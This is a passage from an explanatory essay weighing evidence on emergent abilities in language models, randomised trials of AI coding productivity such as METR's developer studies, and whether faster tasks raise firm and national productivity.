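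They then looked at BIG-Bench, where researchers had used 39 main measures. More than 92% of the jumps that Jason Wei had listed appeared under just two of them, one scoring exact matches and the other scoring whether the model chose the right option. This doesn't show that those jumps would vanish under another measure, and it would be less striking if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two measures anyway. LaMDA provides more direct evidence, because its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they switched to a measure based on the probabilities it gave to the options. They also produced jumps deliberately, using small networks that compress and rebuild photographs. These networks improve smoothly with size, but they seemed to gain the ability suddenly when the researchers counted only pictures whose error fell below a cutoff.

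"The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric," Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. The paper is more cautious, saying that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages and that language models may still have emergent ones.

### Jumps that remain under a smooth measure

Multiple-choice exams are harder for this theory to explain, because the answer is a single letter and there are no token probabilities to multiply together. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and school maths problems in each language, models did no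 better than guessing until their loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. A small model trained long enough to reach a given loss did about as well as a large one with the same loss, so Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size.

They repeated the two exams with smooth measures, and the threshold was still there. One measure was the probability that the model gave to the right option. Another was the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the truth, so that lower is better. Giving 25% to each of four options scores

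0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Before the threshold, the models' Brier scores fell but stayed at or above 0.75. The models were becoming less confidently wrong without learning which answers were right. A smoothly improving Brier score can therefore hide a real threshold, and this may be part of what happened with LaMDA. Du and colleagues also included a reading test in much the same multiple-choice format as MMLU. Scores on it rose smoothly from the start, so the format alone doesn't produce a flat line followed by a climb.

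It is less clear what the models learned at 2.2. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, point out that MMLU scores jump once a model learns how to answer multiple-choice questions. Part of the jump could be a sudden gain in exam technique while knowledge of law or history grows steadily. The maths problems aren't multiple-choice, but Du and colleagues didn't try smooth measures on them.

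*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers by a single token, and the measure was the probability it gave to the right one. That probability stayed very low for much of the training, then shot up between one saved copy of the model and the next, at the same moment that the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, it could do most of the task too. This is good evidence of a sudden change inside the model, and neither long answers nor strict marking can explain it. But the models were tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters, and the jump came during training, whereas the original claim was about jumps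 between one model size and the next.

Luck can also affect whether an ability seems to appear suddenly. Developers start each training run from random numbers, set by a "seed", and usually train only one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add long numbers, using 200 seeds for each size. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add numbers longer than any they had trained on and a group that mostly couldn't. This split remained under a smooth measure. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size.

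If 30% of training runs succeed at one model size and 70% at the next, the average rises steadily. But a developer who trains one model of each size has a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a sudden new ability. Another developer using the same recipe might see two failures. On this account, each model's jump is real, but the ability doesn't appear at any special size. Zhao and colleagues found similar groups of successful and failed runs when they partly reset and retrained a language model 80 times, though nobody has trained a leading model that many times.

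### Could anyone have seen the jump coming?

Wei and colleagues' definition combines two claims, that an ability appears abruptly and that nobody could have predicted it. An abrupt change can still be predictable, as when ice melts at a temperature known in advance.

One might forecast a steep curve with the formula p¹⁰ by predicting p, which changes smoothly, and raising it to the tenth power. But small errors in p produce much larger errors in the forecast. If someone predicts a p of 0.9, they will expect the model to get 35% of whole answers right, but it will get 25% right if p is actually 0.87 and 48% if p is 0.93.

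People usually need the whole answer. A payment to an account number with one wrong digit won't reach the right person. Discussing the mirage argument in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) say that the measure that matters in practice may be all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want. So even if every jump came from the scoring, someone would still have to forecast when a model will become useful or dangerous.

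Forecasting is much easier once models have begun to succeed at a task. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models that used a thousandth of its computing power, as *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* recounts. However, results on individual problems didn't always improve with model size.

Snell and colleagues tried the harder case, in which every available model still scores no better than chance. They used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model begins to succeed at a higher loss than it would without fine-tuning, and more examples raise that loss further. They fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the points at which the models began to succeed, and extended it back to the handful of examples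 that fit in a prompt. On four benchmarks, they predicted to within 0.1 the loss at which larger models would begin to succeed.

A margin of 0.1 is fairly generous, although many of the errors were much smaller. By Snell and colleagues' conversion for Meta's LLaMA 2 family, a difference of about 0.15 separates a model with 70 billion parameters from one with about 325 billion. The method also worked only a short way ahead. The models whose scores began to climb had used about four times as much computing power as the models used to make the forecast on MMLU and the maths problems, and only about twice as much on the other two benchmarks. The larger models already existed, so these weren't forecasts in the ordinary sense. Snell and colleagues couldn't check their one real prediction, that LLaMA 2 would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, because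 they had no LLaMA 2 model larger than 70 billion.

Later work is mixed. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on how task scores follow from loss and found a close fit to a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that forecasts that work in controlled experiments often fail in realistic ones, where developers train their models in different ways.

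Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had more success. They gave a model an expert's written solution and measured how well the model predicted each next token, since a model that can't yet solve a problem may still follow someone else's solution. From the early part of one training run, they forecast scores on ten benchmarks after about 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 from computing power. But their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, and they haven't shown that it works across models of different sizes or can forecast scores on hard reasoning problems.

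### Registering forecasts before the next model

Both sides now accept that strict scoring can make steady progress look sudden, and that it did so in some of the published cases. Schaeffer and colleagues allow that other abilities may really appear suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains some jumps but not all. The two sides could still disagree about how common real jumps are in large models and whether anyone can predict them.

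The gradualist, who expects steady, predictable progress, and the opponent, who is sceptical about forecasting, could test both points on the next model from an open developer such as Marin. Each would pick 20 tasks on which the developer's existing models still score within two points of guessing. Half of the tasks would have one-token answers, so that a jump on those tasks couldn't be explained by errors compounding across tokens. Every task would have several thousand questions, kept private until the end.

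The developer trains ten copies of each small model with different seeds, and both sides study them. They then register their forecasts and a digital fingerprint of the questions, which would reveal any later change. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, which tested how well AI and other methods could forecast real training runs. None of the methods could reliably spot a run that was going to fail, so the two sides also need to agree on what happens if their run fails. The developer only then trains a model with ten times the computing power of the largest small one, using the same recipe.

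For each task, both sides give a probability that the new model will beat guessing by at least 20 points. A sceptic who thinks new abilities are unpredictable should expect the gradualist to do no better than someone who gives every task the same probability. If the sceptic gives every task 25%, and the model reaches the 20-point threshold on ten of the 40 tasks, the average squared gap between the sceptic's probabilities and the results is 0.1875. If the gradualist gave 90% to eight of those ten tasks and 10% to the other 32, the gradualist's average would be 0.05, where lower is better.

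They could agree that the sceptic concedes if the gradualist's figure is at most half the sceptic's, and that the gradualist concedes if it is less than 10% below the sceptic's. Anything in between is a draw. The test is also a draw if fewer than five tasks take off, because there would be too few new abilities to predict.

The gradualist and the sceptic would test whether the jumps are real by measuring the probability that the new model assigns to the right answers. For each task, the gradualist would first register a range that should contain this probability 90% of the time. If the ranges are well calibrated, the new model should score above them on about two of the 40 tasks. Scoring above them on ten or more would be strong evidence of real jumps, and the gradualist would concede that point. If the model scores above them on four or fewer, the sceptic would concede that these abilities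 had grown steadily. Ideally, the developer would train two or three copies of the large model, since a single copy might do unusually well because of its random seed.

The gradualist could be wrong about whether abilities jump and still forecast the jumps successfully, for instance by noticing that a few of the ten copies of a small model had already learned a task. That result should be fairly reassuring to someone whose main fear is an ability that arrives without warning, at least for tasks like these.

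## What can randomised trials of AI at work tell the two sides?

A model can gain a new ability without making anyone's work faster. People who expect fast transformation and people who expect slow diffusion disagree about what happens when somebody uses AI on the job, and a randomised trial looks like a fair way to test this. Researchers randomly choose which tasks people may use AI for, so the tasks with and without it should be similar on average, and a large difference in completion time is probably due to AI.

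Researchers use "uplift" to mean the gain in speed or output from working with AI rather than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

Neither side signed a prediction before the best-known trials, but their views imply rough ones. Someone who expects fast transformation should predict that AI will save a lot of time on real tasks, perhaps a third or more, and that the savings will grow with each generation of models. Someone who expects slow diffusion should predict much smaller savings on real tasks than on well-defined exercises, because real work depends on unwritten knowledge and has to satisfy other people. But they could also accept a saving of a third and say that firms will take decades to make use of it. A large saving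 would therefore be weaker evidence against slow diffusion than no saving would be against fast transformation.

Early trials seemed to favour the fast camp. In one, programmers all built the same very basic web server, and those using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished 56% faster. But the training data contains a lot of similar code, and the task is unlike most of what programmers do all day. Other trials used real work but counted lines of code or proposed changes, and AI can increase both without helping programmers get more done.

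### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

To avoid these problems, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed 16 developers on real tasks the developers had listed in advance. Their paper, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, reports the METR trial behind the programmer test at the start. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

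The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss for each task then determined whether they could use AI, which was allowed on 136 tasks and forbidden on 110. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they spent, including time on any changes that reviewers asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour. It also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

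For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the forecasts and the result work out as follows:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them 20% of their time. The interval around the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the data were compatible with a very small slowdown but not with anything like the forecast savings. The raw difference was 34%, which Becker and colleagues adjusted because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

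The recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects extremely well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge.

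One participant's account suggests how people can feel fast while working slowly. Domenic Denicola maintains jsdom, a project that imitates much of a web browser. Writing a large number of tests took 4 hours and 20 minutes with AI instead of the expected hour. The AI kept failing to follow the project's style, so someone had to check everything it wrote. Denicola found that trying to make the AI do all the work was like playing a game and more fun than writing similar code by hand, but didn't think it was faster.

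### How each side read the slowdown

Fortune reported that the research challenged the dominant view of AI and efficiency at work. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) treats the trial as the most striking example of AI falling short of expectations. People who expect slow diffusion could reasonably feel encouraged, because the trial tested capable tools on real work and experts had overestimated the benefit.

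Optimists mostly blamed the auxiliary assumptions. Willison thought AI coding tools have a steep learning curve and pointed out that 56% of the developers had never used Cursor. The evidence for this is mixed. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. Denicola, who was new to this way of working, also doubted that inexperience explained much. But Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, partly attributed the mismatch between felt and actual speed to inexperience.

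A better excuse was that the tools were already out of date. Another participant noted in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the models had become much more capable since February 2025. Denicola expected the largest future gains to come from running many AI agents at once, but the participants had worked on one task at a time.

Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to new projects, unfamiliar code or future models. The trial is therefore weak evidence about what AI will do to the economy by 2035, though it is good evidence against the claim that the tools of early 2025 sped up nearly all programmers. Few people on either side had predicted a slowdown, which also limits how much the result favours the doubters. If a doubter would have given a slowdown a 15% chance and an enthusiast 5%, the likelihood ratio is 3, and an observer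 who started at 50% should become 75% confident in the doubter's view.

METR considered presenting the result differently, since it thought the finding that people misjudge their own speed was more robust than the slowdown and more likely to hold elsewhere. It still put the slowdown in the headline, even though that result was in some tension with METR's own work on the length of tasks that AI can complete, and many of its researchers thought AI was advancing quickly. People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. In the Copilot trial, programmers guessed that they had gained about 35%, which was too low.

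### The developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones did more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they didn't trust the data.

Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out AI having no effect on speed. People online still claimed that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrected that claim.

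METR (2026) gives several reasons for distrusting the estimates. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Some developers abandoned tasks after the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

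METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made all this worse. Time had also become hard to measure. If a developer sets three agents to work on three tasks and all are done an hour later, each task took an hour by the clock but perhaps 20 minutes of the developer's attention. A trial that records an hour for each task will miss most of the gain.

A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 75% on the other two. All ten tasks take 20 hours by hand and 15.4 with AI, a saving of 23%. If the developer keeps the last two out of the trial, the other eight take 16 hours by hand and 14.4 with AI, and the measured saving is only 10%.

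The developer might also have a colleague with ten similar tasks who refuses to join the trial, and for whom AI would halve the time on every task. Together, the two developers would save 36.5% of their time with AI, but the trial would still show a saving of 10%. The coin toss can't correct this selection bias, because people decide what to leave out before the toss.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. This seems likely, but it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up most. Developers in the first trial misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. That weakens METR's conclusion but doesn't refute it, because they could have been wrong about the average effect and still right about which tasks benefit most.

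Both sides could have predicted the small measured savings. Doubters would expect them because they think AI doesn't help much, and enthusiasts would expect them because the people keenest on AI did not take part. The results are therefore about equally likely under either view (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so they do little to settle the disagreement.

### Faster at what?

AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing code changes. Without AI, each document or code change takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. With AI, a code change takes half an hour, so the engineer, still spending four hours on each kind of work, produces four documents and eight code changes.

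The work the engineer did in a day before AI took eight hours and would now take six, so the engineer is 33% faster at it. The work the engineer does in a day now would have taken 12 hours without AI and takes eight, a speedup of 50%. The gain in value should lie between these two figures. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%.

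The gap widens when AI makes a task much faster. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the same calculation gives 67% on the old tasks, 200% on the new ones and 124% in value. METR calls the extreme case a "Cadillac task", one that people do only because AI has made it so quick. Kwa's examples include redoing a project's entire statistical method for one quick check. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) describes how one of the two builds personal apps with AI that would once have taken months. Somebody who never thought the apps were worth making by hand probably doesn't get much value from them, even though the gain in productivity can feel enormous. This may also partly explain why AI increases the code that developers write much more than the software they release, as MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes.

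METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey published in May 2026. It asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made them at their tasks, and how much more valuable it made their work to themselves, their team or their managers. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the question.

Task substitution would produce this gap, but the sizes of the reported gains are less reliable. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's trial were working more slowly with AI but believed they were working faster. The survey and the trial covered different people and used different measures, so their findings don't contradict each other. Still, people who misjudge their speed probably don't judge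 the value of their work much better. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven people who claimed the largest gains, and was confident that both had overstated them. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more accurate or too cautious.

### Can the control group survive?

A trial of this kind needs people to do some of their work without AI, which becomes more expensive as AI improves. If AI cuts a 20-hour task to two hours, somebody has to pay for 18 extra hours each time the task is done without it. People may also get out of practice. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. A developer who has relied on agents for a year might struggle without them, even if they worked quickly before AI. Enthusiasts could count the resulting gap between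 work with and without AI as uplift, while doubters could attribute it to dependence.

Researchers can keep a willing control group by giving it an older AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave each participant either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

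The pilot is relevant to whether gains grow with each generation of models, which is part of what the fast camp predicts. But it doesn't show how either model compares with working without AI. An enthusiast who thinks Opus 4.6 tripled people's speed on this task can conclude that Fable 5 makes them 5.4 times as fast, while a doubter who thinks Opus 4.6 made no difference will put the figure at 1.8. The doubter could also object that running time is easy to measure, and that AI does best when it can check its progress against a number.

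Fixed tasks stop developers from withholding the ones they would hate to do by hand, but they are less realistic, because developers don't have years of experience with a task that a researcher has just given them. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off in earlier research, where studies that let developers bring their own work have had to be small. The two sides could avoid this trade-off by having a colleague pick the tasks from a project's existing backlog, so that the work is real and familiar and the developer can't withhold any of it.

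Short, intensive trials would also help, because more people will give up AI for two weeks at $150 an hour than for several months at $50. But two weeks is too short to show whether code written with AI becomes harder to maintain, which a doubter may care about most.

METR is also considering tossing the coin once for each person, who would then work with AI on everything or on nothing. This lets people run several agents at once and removes most of the reason to withhold tasks. It also makes refusals more likely, and it needs many more participants, because some developers produce several times as much as others whatever tools they use. Suppose that the standard deviation of developers' output is 60% of the average. With 28 people in each group, about the size of METR's second trial, the margin of error would be

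1.96 × 60% × √(2/28) = 31%

To bring it down to 10%, the trial would need about 277 people in each group. Paying both groups for two weeks at $150 an hour would cost about $6.6 million. Adjusting for how much each person produced before the trial could considerably reduce the number of people needed.

They would also need to agree on what to count. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures in research on coding assistants and productivity, though a typical study uses about five. For this trial, both sides could probably agree to measure how much backlog work passes review within the two weeks, with reviewers who don't know which group a developer is in. The enthusiast might predict at least 30% more from the group with AI, and the doubter less than 10% more.

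To account for people who refuse to join a trial, the two sides could ask every candidate, before random assignment, for the lowest pay at which they would work without AI for two weeks, and accept as many as the budget allows. METR has suggested something similar for its next survey, in which some respondents would actually lose their AI tools for a month. In the 2026 survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for that long. A high price could mean that AI makes someone much faster, or only that they enjoy using it, as Denicola did. If the participants who asked for the most money also gained the most from AI, the people who stayed out would probably have gained even more, and the doubter should accept that the measured uplift is too low. If the price were unrelated to the gain, the enthusiast could no longer blame a small result on the refusals.

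## Do faster tasks lead to faster economic change?

Even a perfect trial of AI at work would only show how much faster some people finish some tasks. Some of that gain can be lost at each of the three steps needed to change an economy. The time saved has to let people get more done overall, the extra work has to become products that customers want, and this has to happen in enough firms to raise national productivity, which statisticians usually measure as output per hour worked.

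The two camps can agree that AI speeds up a worker's tasks. They disagree about what happens when the extra output reaches the rest of the firm, where other people have to check, approve and sell it.

### A fast step in a slow process

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four to discover and six to test. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, discovery takes 0.4 years and the whole process takes 6.4 years, about 1.56 times as fast as before.

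This calculation is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors can't help with the parts of a program that have to run in sequence. If p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets,

speedup of the whole = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

For the drug, that is 1 / (0.6 + 0.04) = 1.56. Making discovery instant would only raise it to 1 / 0.6, or 1.67. Speeding up a larger share of the process helps much more. If 70% of the work became ten times as fast, the whole process would be 2.7 times as fast, and with 90% it would be 5.3 times as fast. Speeding up the last tenth as well would raise that to 10.

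Both camps can accept this formula, but they disagree about how much of the work will stay slow. If AI eventually does nearly all of the work, small gains today are weak evidence of what will happen then.

### Can better AI remove the slow steps?

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI will spread slowly through the economy. They expect transformative economic effects to take decades, because inventing a method, building a product from it and getting people to use it happen at different speeds. Firms and governments then have to change how they are organised, which is often the slowest part.

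In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of these limits lie outside the technology, so improving it can't remove them. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the disadvantages of not modernising are obvious. Some gains also cancel out. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many briefs, neither gets closer to winning. They also criticise people for confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

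Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI's abilities to stop improving. They say a disappointing new model shouldn't count as evidence for their view, nor a breakthrough as evidence against it, so a test of scaling or reasoning is not a crux for them. But they say their claims about barriers will face a much harder test once AI passes the capability thresholds for large real-world effects. If hospitals, courts and old manufacturers reorganised around AI within a few years of that point, and produced far more as a result, that would be strong evidence against slow diffusion.

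On the opposing account, AI differs from electricity because it can do much of the adapting itself. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay about Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, suggests two replies their opponents might give. AI might fit itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to restructure the job. Start-ups or lightly regulated countries might also adopt AI early and outcompete everyone else, so the economy could change even if slow firms didn't. Kapoor and colleagues attribute a stronger version to many heads of AI companies, in which superintelligence removes the bottlenecks.

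This account would be hard to defend if AI could do nearly all of some job cheaply and reliably for several years, but the firms that used it most neither produced much more nor took customers from their rivals.

### From more code to more software

Programming is the best place to look for early evidence, because AI is more advanced there than in most other work. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer got accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

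The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that using AI multiplied output by 1.46. The gain was only about 12% when a developer started, and it grew with use.

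The tools were not assigned at random, and the estimate depends on the method. Two alternative methods estimated the average effect of adopting AI at about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He et al. think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

The extra code created a bottleneck in review. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of all pull requests that developers later had to undo didn't increase.

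A supporter of rapid change can point out that this firm found a slow human step and handed much of it to AI within a year. A supporter of slow diffusion can reply that the firm merely checked its code less carefully, and that problems will show up later. The study can't rule this out, because it didn't directly measure defects or how hard the code is to maintain. The firm was also an unusually favourable case, with no limits on what its developers could spend on AI. Even there, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones. The 12% gain could have been due to chance, and much of the economy probably resembles the older projects.

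Much also has to happen after a pull request before customers get the software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and measured their output at several stages. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the year of adoption were probably using AI privately.

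Developers who had adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work alone wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes, which is the often-quoted 180% rise in coding activity. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that people can use.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and at zero they are like left and right shoes, where extra lefts are useless. In a simplified version of their model, the two inputs matter equally and the amount of human work stays the same:

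output = [0.5 × (AI output)⁻³ + 0.5 × (human work)⁻³]^(−1/3)

Doubling the AI output from 1 to 2 raises the total by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. If the result then has to pass through another human stage of the same kind, the final gain from unlimited AI output is 10%.

They also checked whether more software reached users, on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and on the download site SourceForge. More new apps appeared overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. More of them had almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which. The data also exclude software that companies build for themselves, where AI may be helping a great deal.

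This is fairly good evidence for slow diffusion with the tools of 2022 to early 2026, but weaker evidence about later tools, which may also take over reviewing and releasing.

The same loss can happen inside a company. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) hears from executives that a few teams of two or three people have become 10 to 100 times more productive, but their companies as a whole have not boomed. These are anecdotes, but by Amdahl's law both can be true. If 1% of a company's work becomes 100 times faster, the company becomes about 1% faster.

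### Jobs and national output

If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, employment should have fallen most in the jobs it does best. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that looked for this pattern. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms had adopted generative AI. Davis found that employment in highly exposed American sectors had lagged since late 2022, but wages there hadn't fallen. Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of occupations was broadly stable.

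The Danish comparison is the most useful of these because it tests a point on which the two explanations differ. If AI caused the fall, the fall should be larger at firms that use AI. The Danish result counts against AI as the main cause, though a firm that doesn't yet use AI might also hire fewer juniors because it expects to adopt it soon. All four studies predate the agents of late 2026.

National figures are even harder to interpret. US output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported 3.6%, also from the bureau. Output per hour rose by about 0.9% from the second quarter to the third, which would come to 3.6% if it continued for a year. Both figures are correct, so enthusiasts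 and doubters can each quote the one that suits their view.

Statisticians can also change how they measure productivity. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) report in *Q3 2026* that output per hour in Britain rose 2.5% over the same year. The figure comes from the first release to use a new method, which records fewer hours worked than the old survey did and therefore shows faster productivity growth. Anyone betting on British productivity would have to specify which method counts.

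*Lab vs. Life* cites a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Even if 3.5% of all work had become ten times faster, output per hour would have risen only 3.3%, and only once. To repeat that gain every year for five years, AI would have to make about 30% of all work twice as fast by the end of the fifth year. Neither the American nor the British figure shows anything on that scale.

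### Why both camps can live with these figures

Productivity growth of 2.1% is consistent with both views. People who expect slow diffusion predicted modest growth. If growth jumped to 5% for a year, they could attribute that to spending on data centres. People who expect fast transformation can say that firms need another year or two, because agents that can work alone for a day are so new.

Either side could also dispute an unfavorable result by appealing to quality. The true gain is larger than it looks if AI improves products in ways that the statistics miss, and smaller if AI-written software is harder to maintain. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

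The hardest excuse to test is that large effects come only after AI passes some threshold. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Amdahl's law makes the idea of a threshold reasonable, since speeding up the last tenth of the work can matter more than speeding up all the rest. But someone who doesn't say where the threshold lies can explain away any number of slow years. Narayanan and Kapoor say that passing a capability threshold is necessary for a large effect but not always sufficient, so no new AI capability can refute them by itself either.

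### Forecasts that already name a number

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public to predict the American economy in 2030 and 2050, both overall and under three scenarios for AI's abilities. In the "rapid" scenario, by 2030 AI can do most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now, although firms may not have adopted it yet. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%. They answered before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and might give a higher figure today.

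Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists what the economists expect if it happens:

| Quantity | Baseline | 2030, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Annual growth of gross domestic product (GDP) | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Annual growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain | 1% | 2% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 6% |

These are large changes, but far smaller than the 15% annual growth in the most extreme of Anthropic's scenarios for 2030, which the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi describes. The economists were also very unsure, and their range for the share of adults in the labour force ran from 54.7% to 62.3%, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. At the upper end, participation could stay almost where it is now even if AI surpassed people at most tasks.

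This fits Karger and colleagues' finding that experts disagree about the long-run economy mostly because they have different views of what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they have different expectations about AI's abilities. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that the pace of AI progress was the main source of disagreement. The finding is the study's most important one for joint tests because, if it holds, two people could agree on every benchmark result for the next five years and still disagree about growth.

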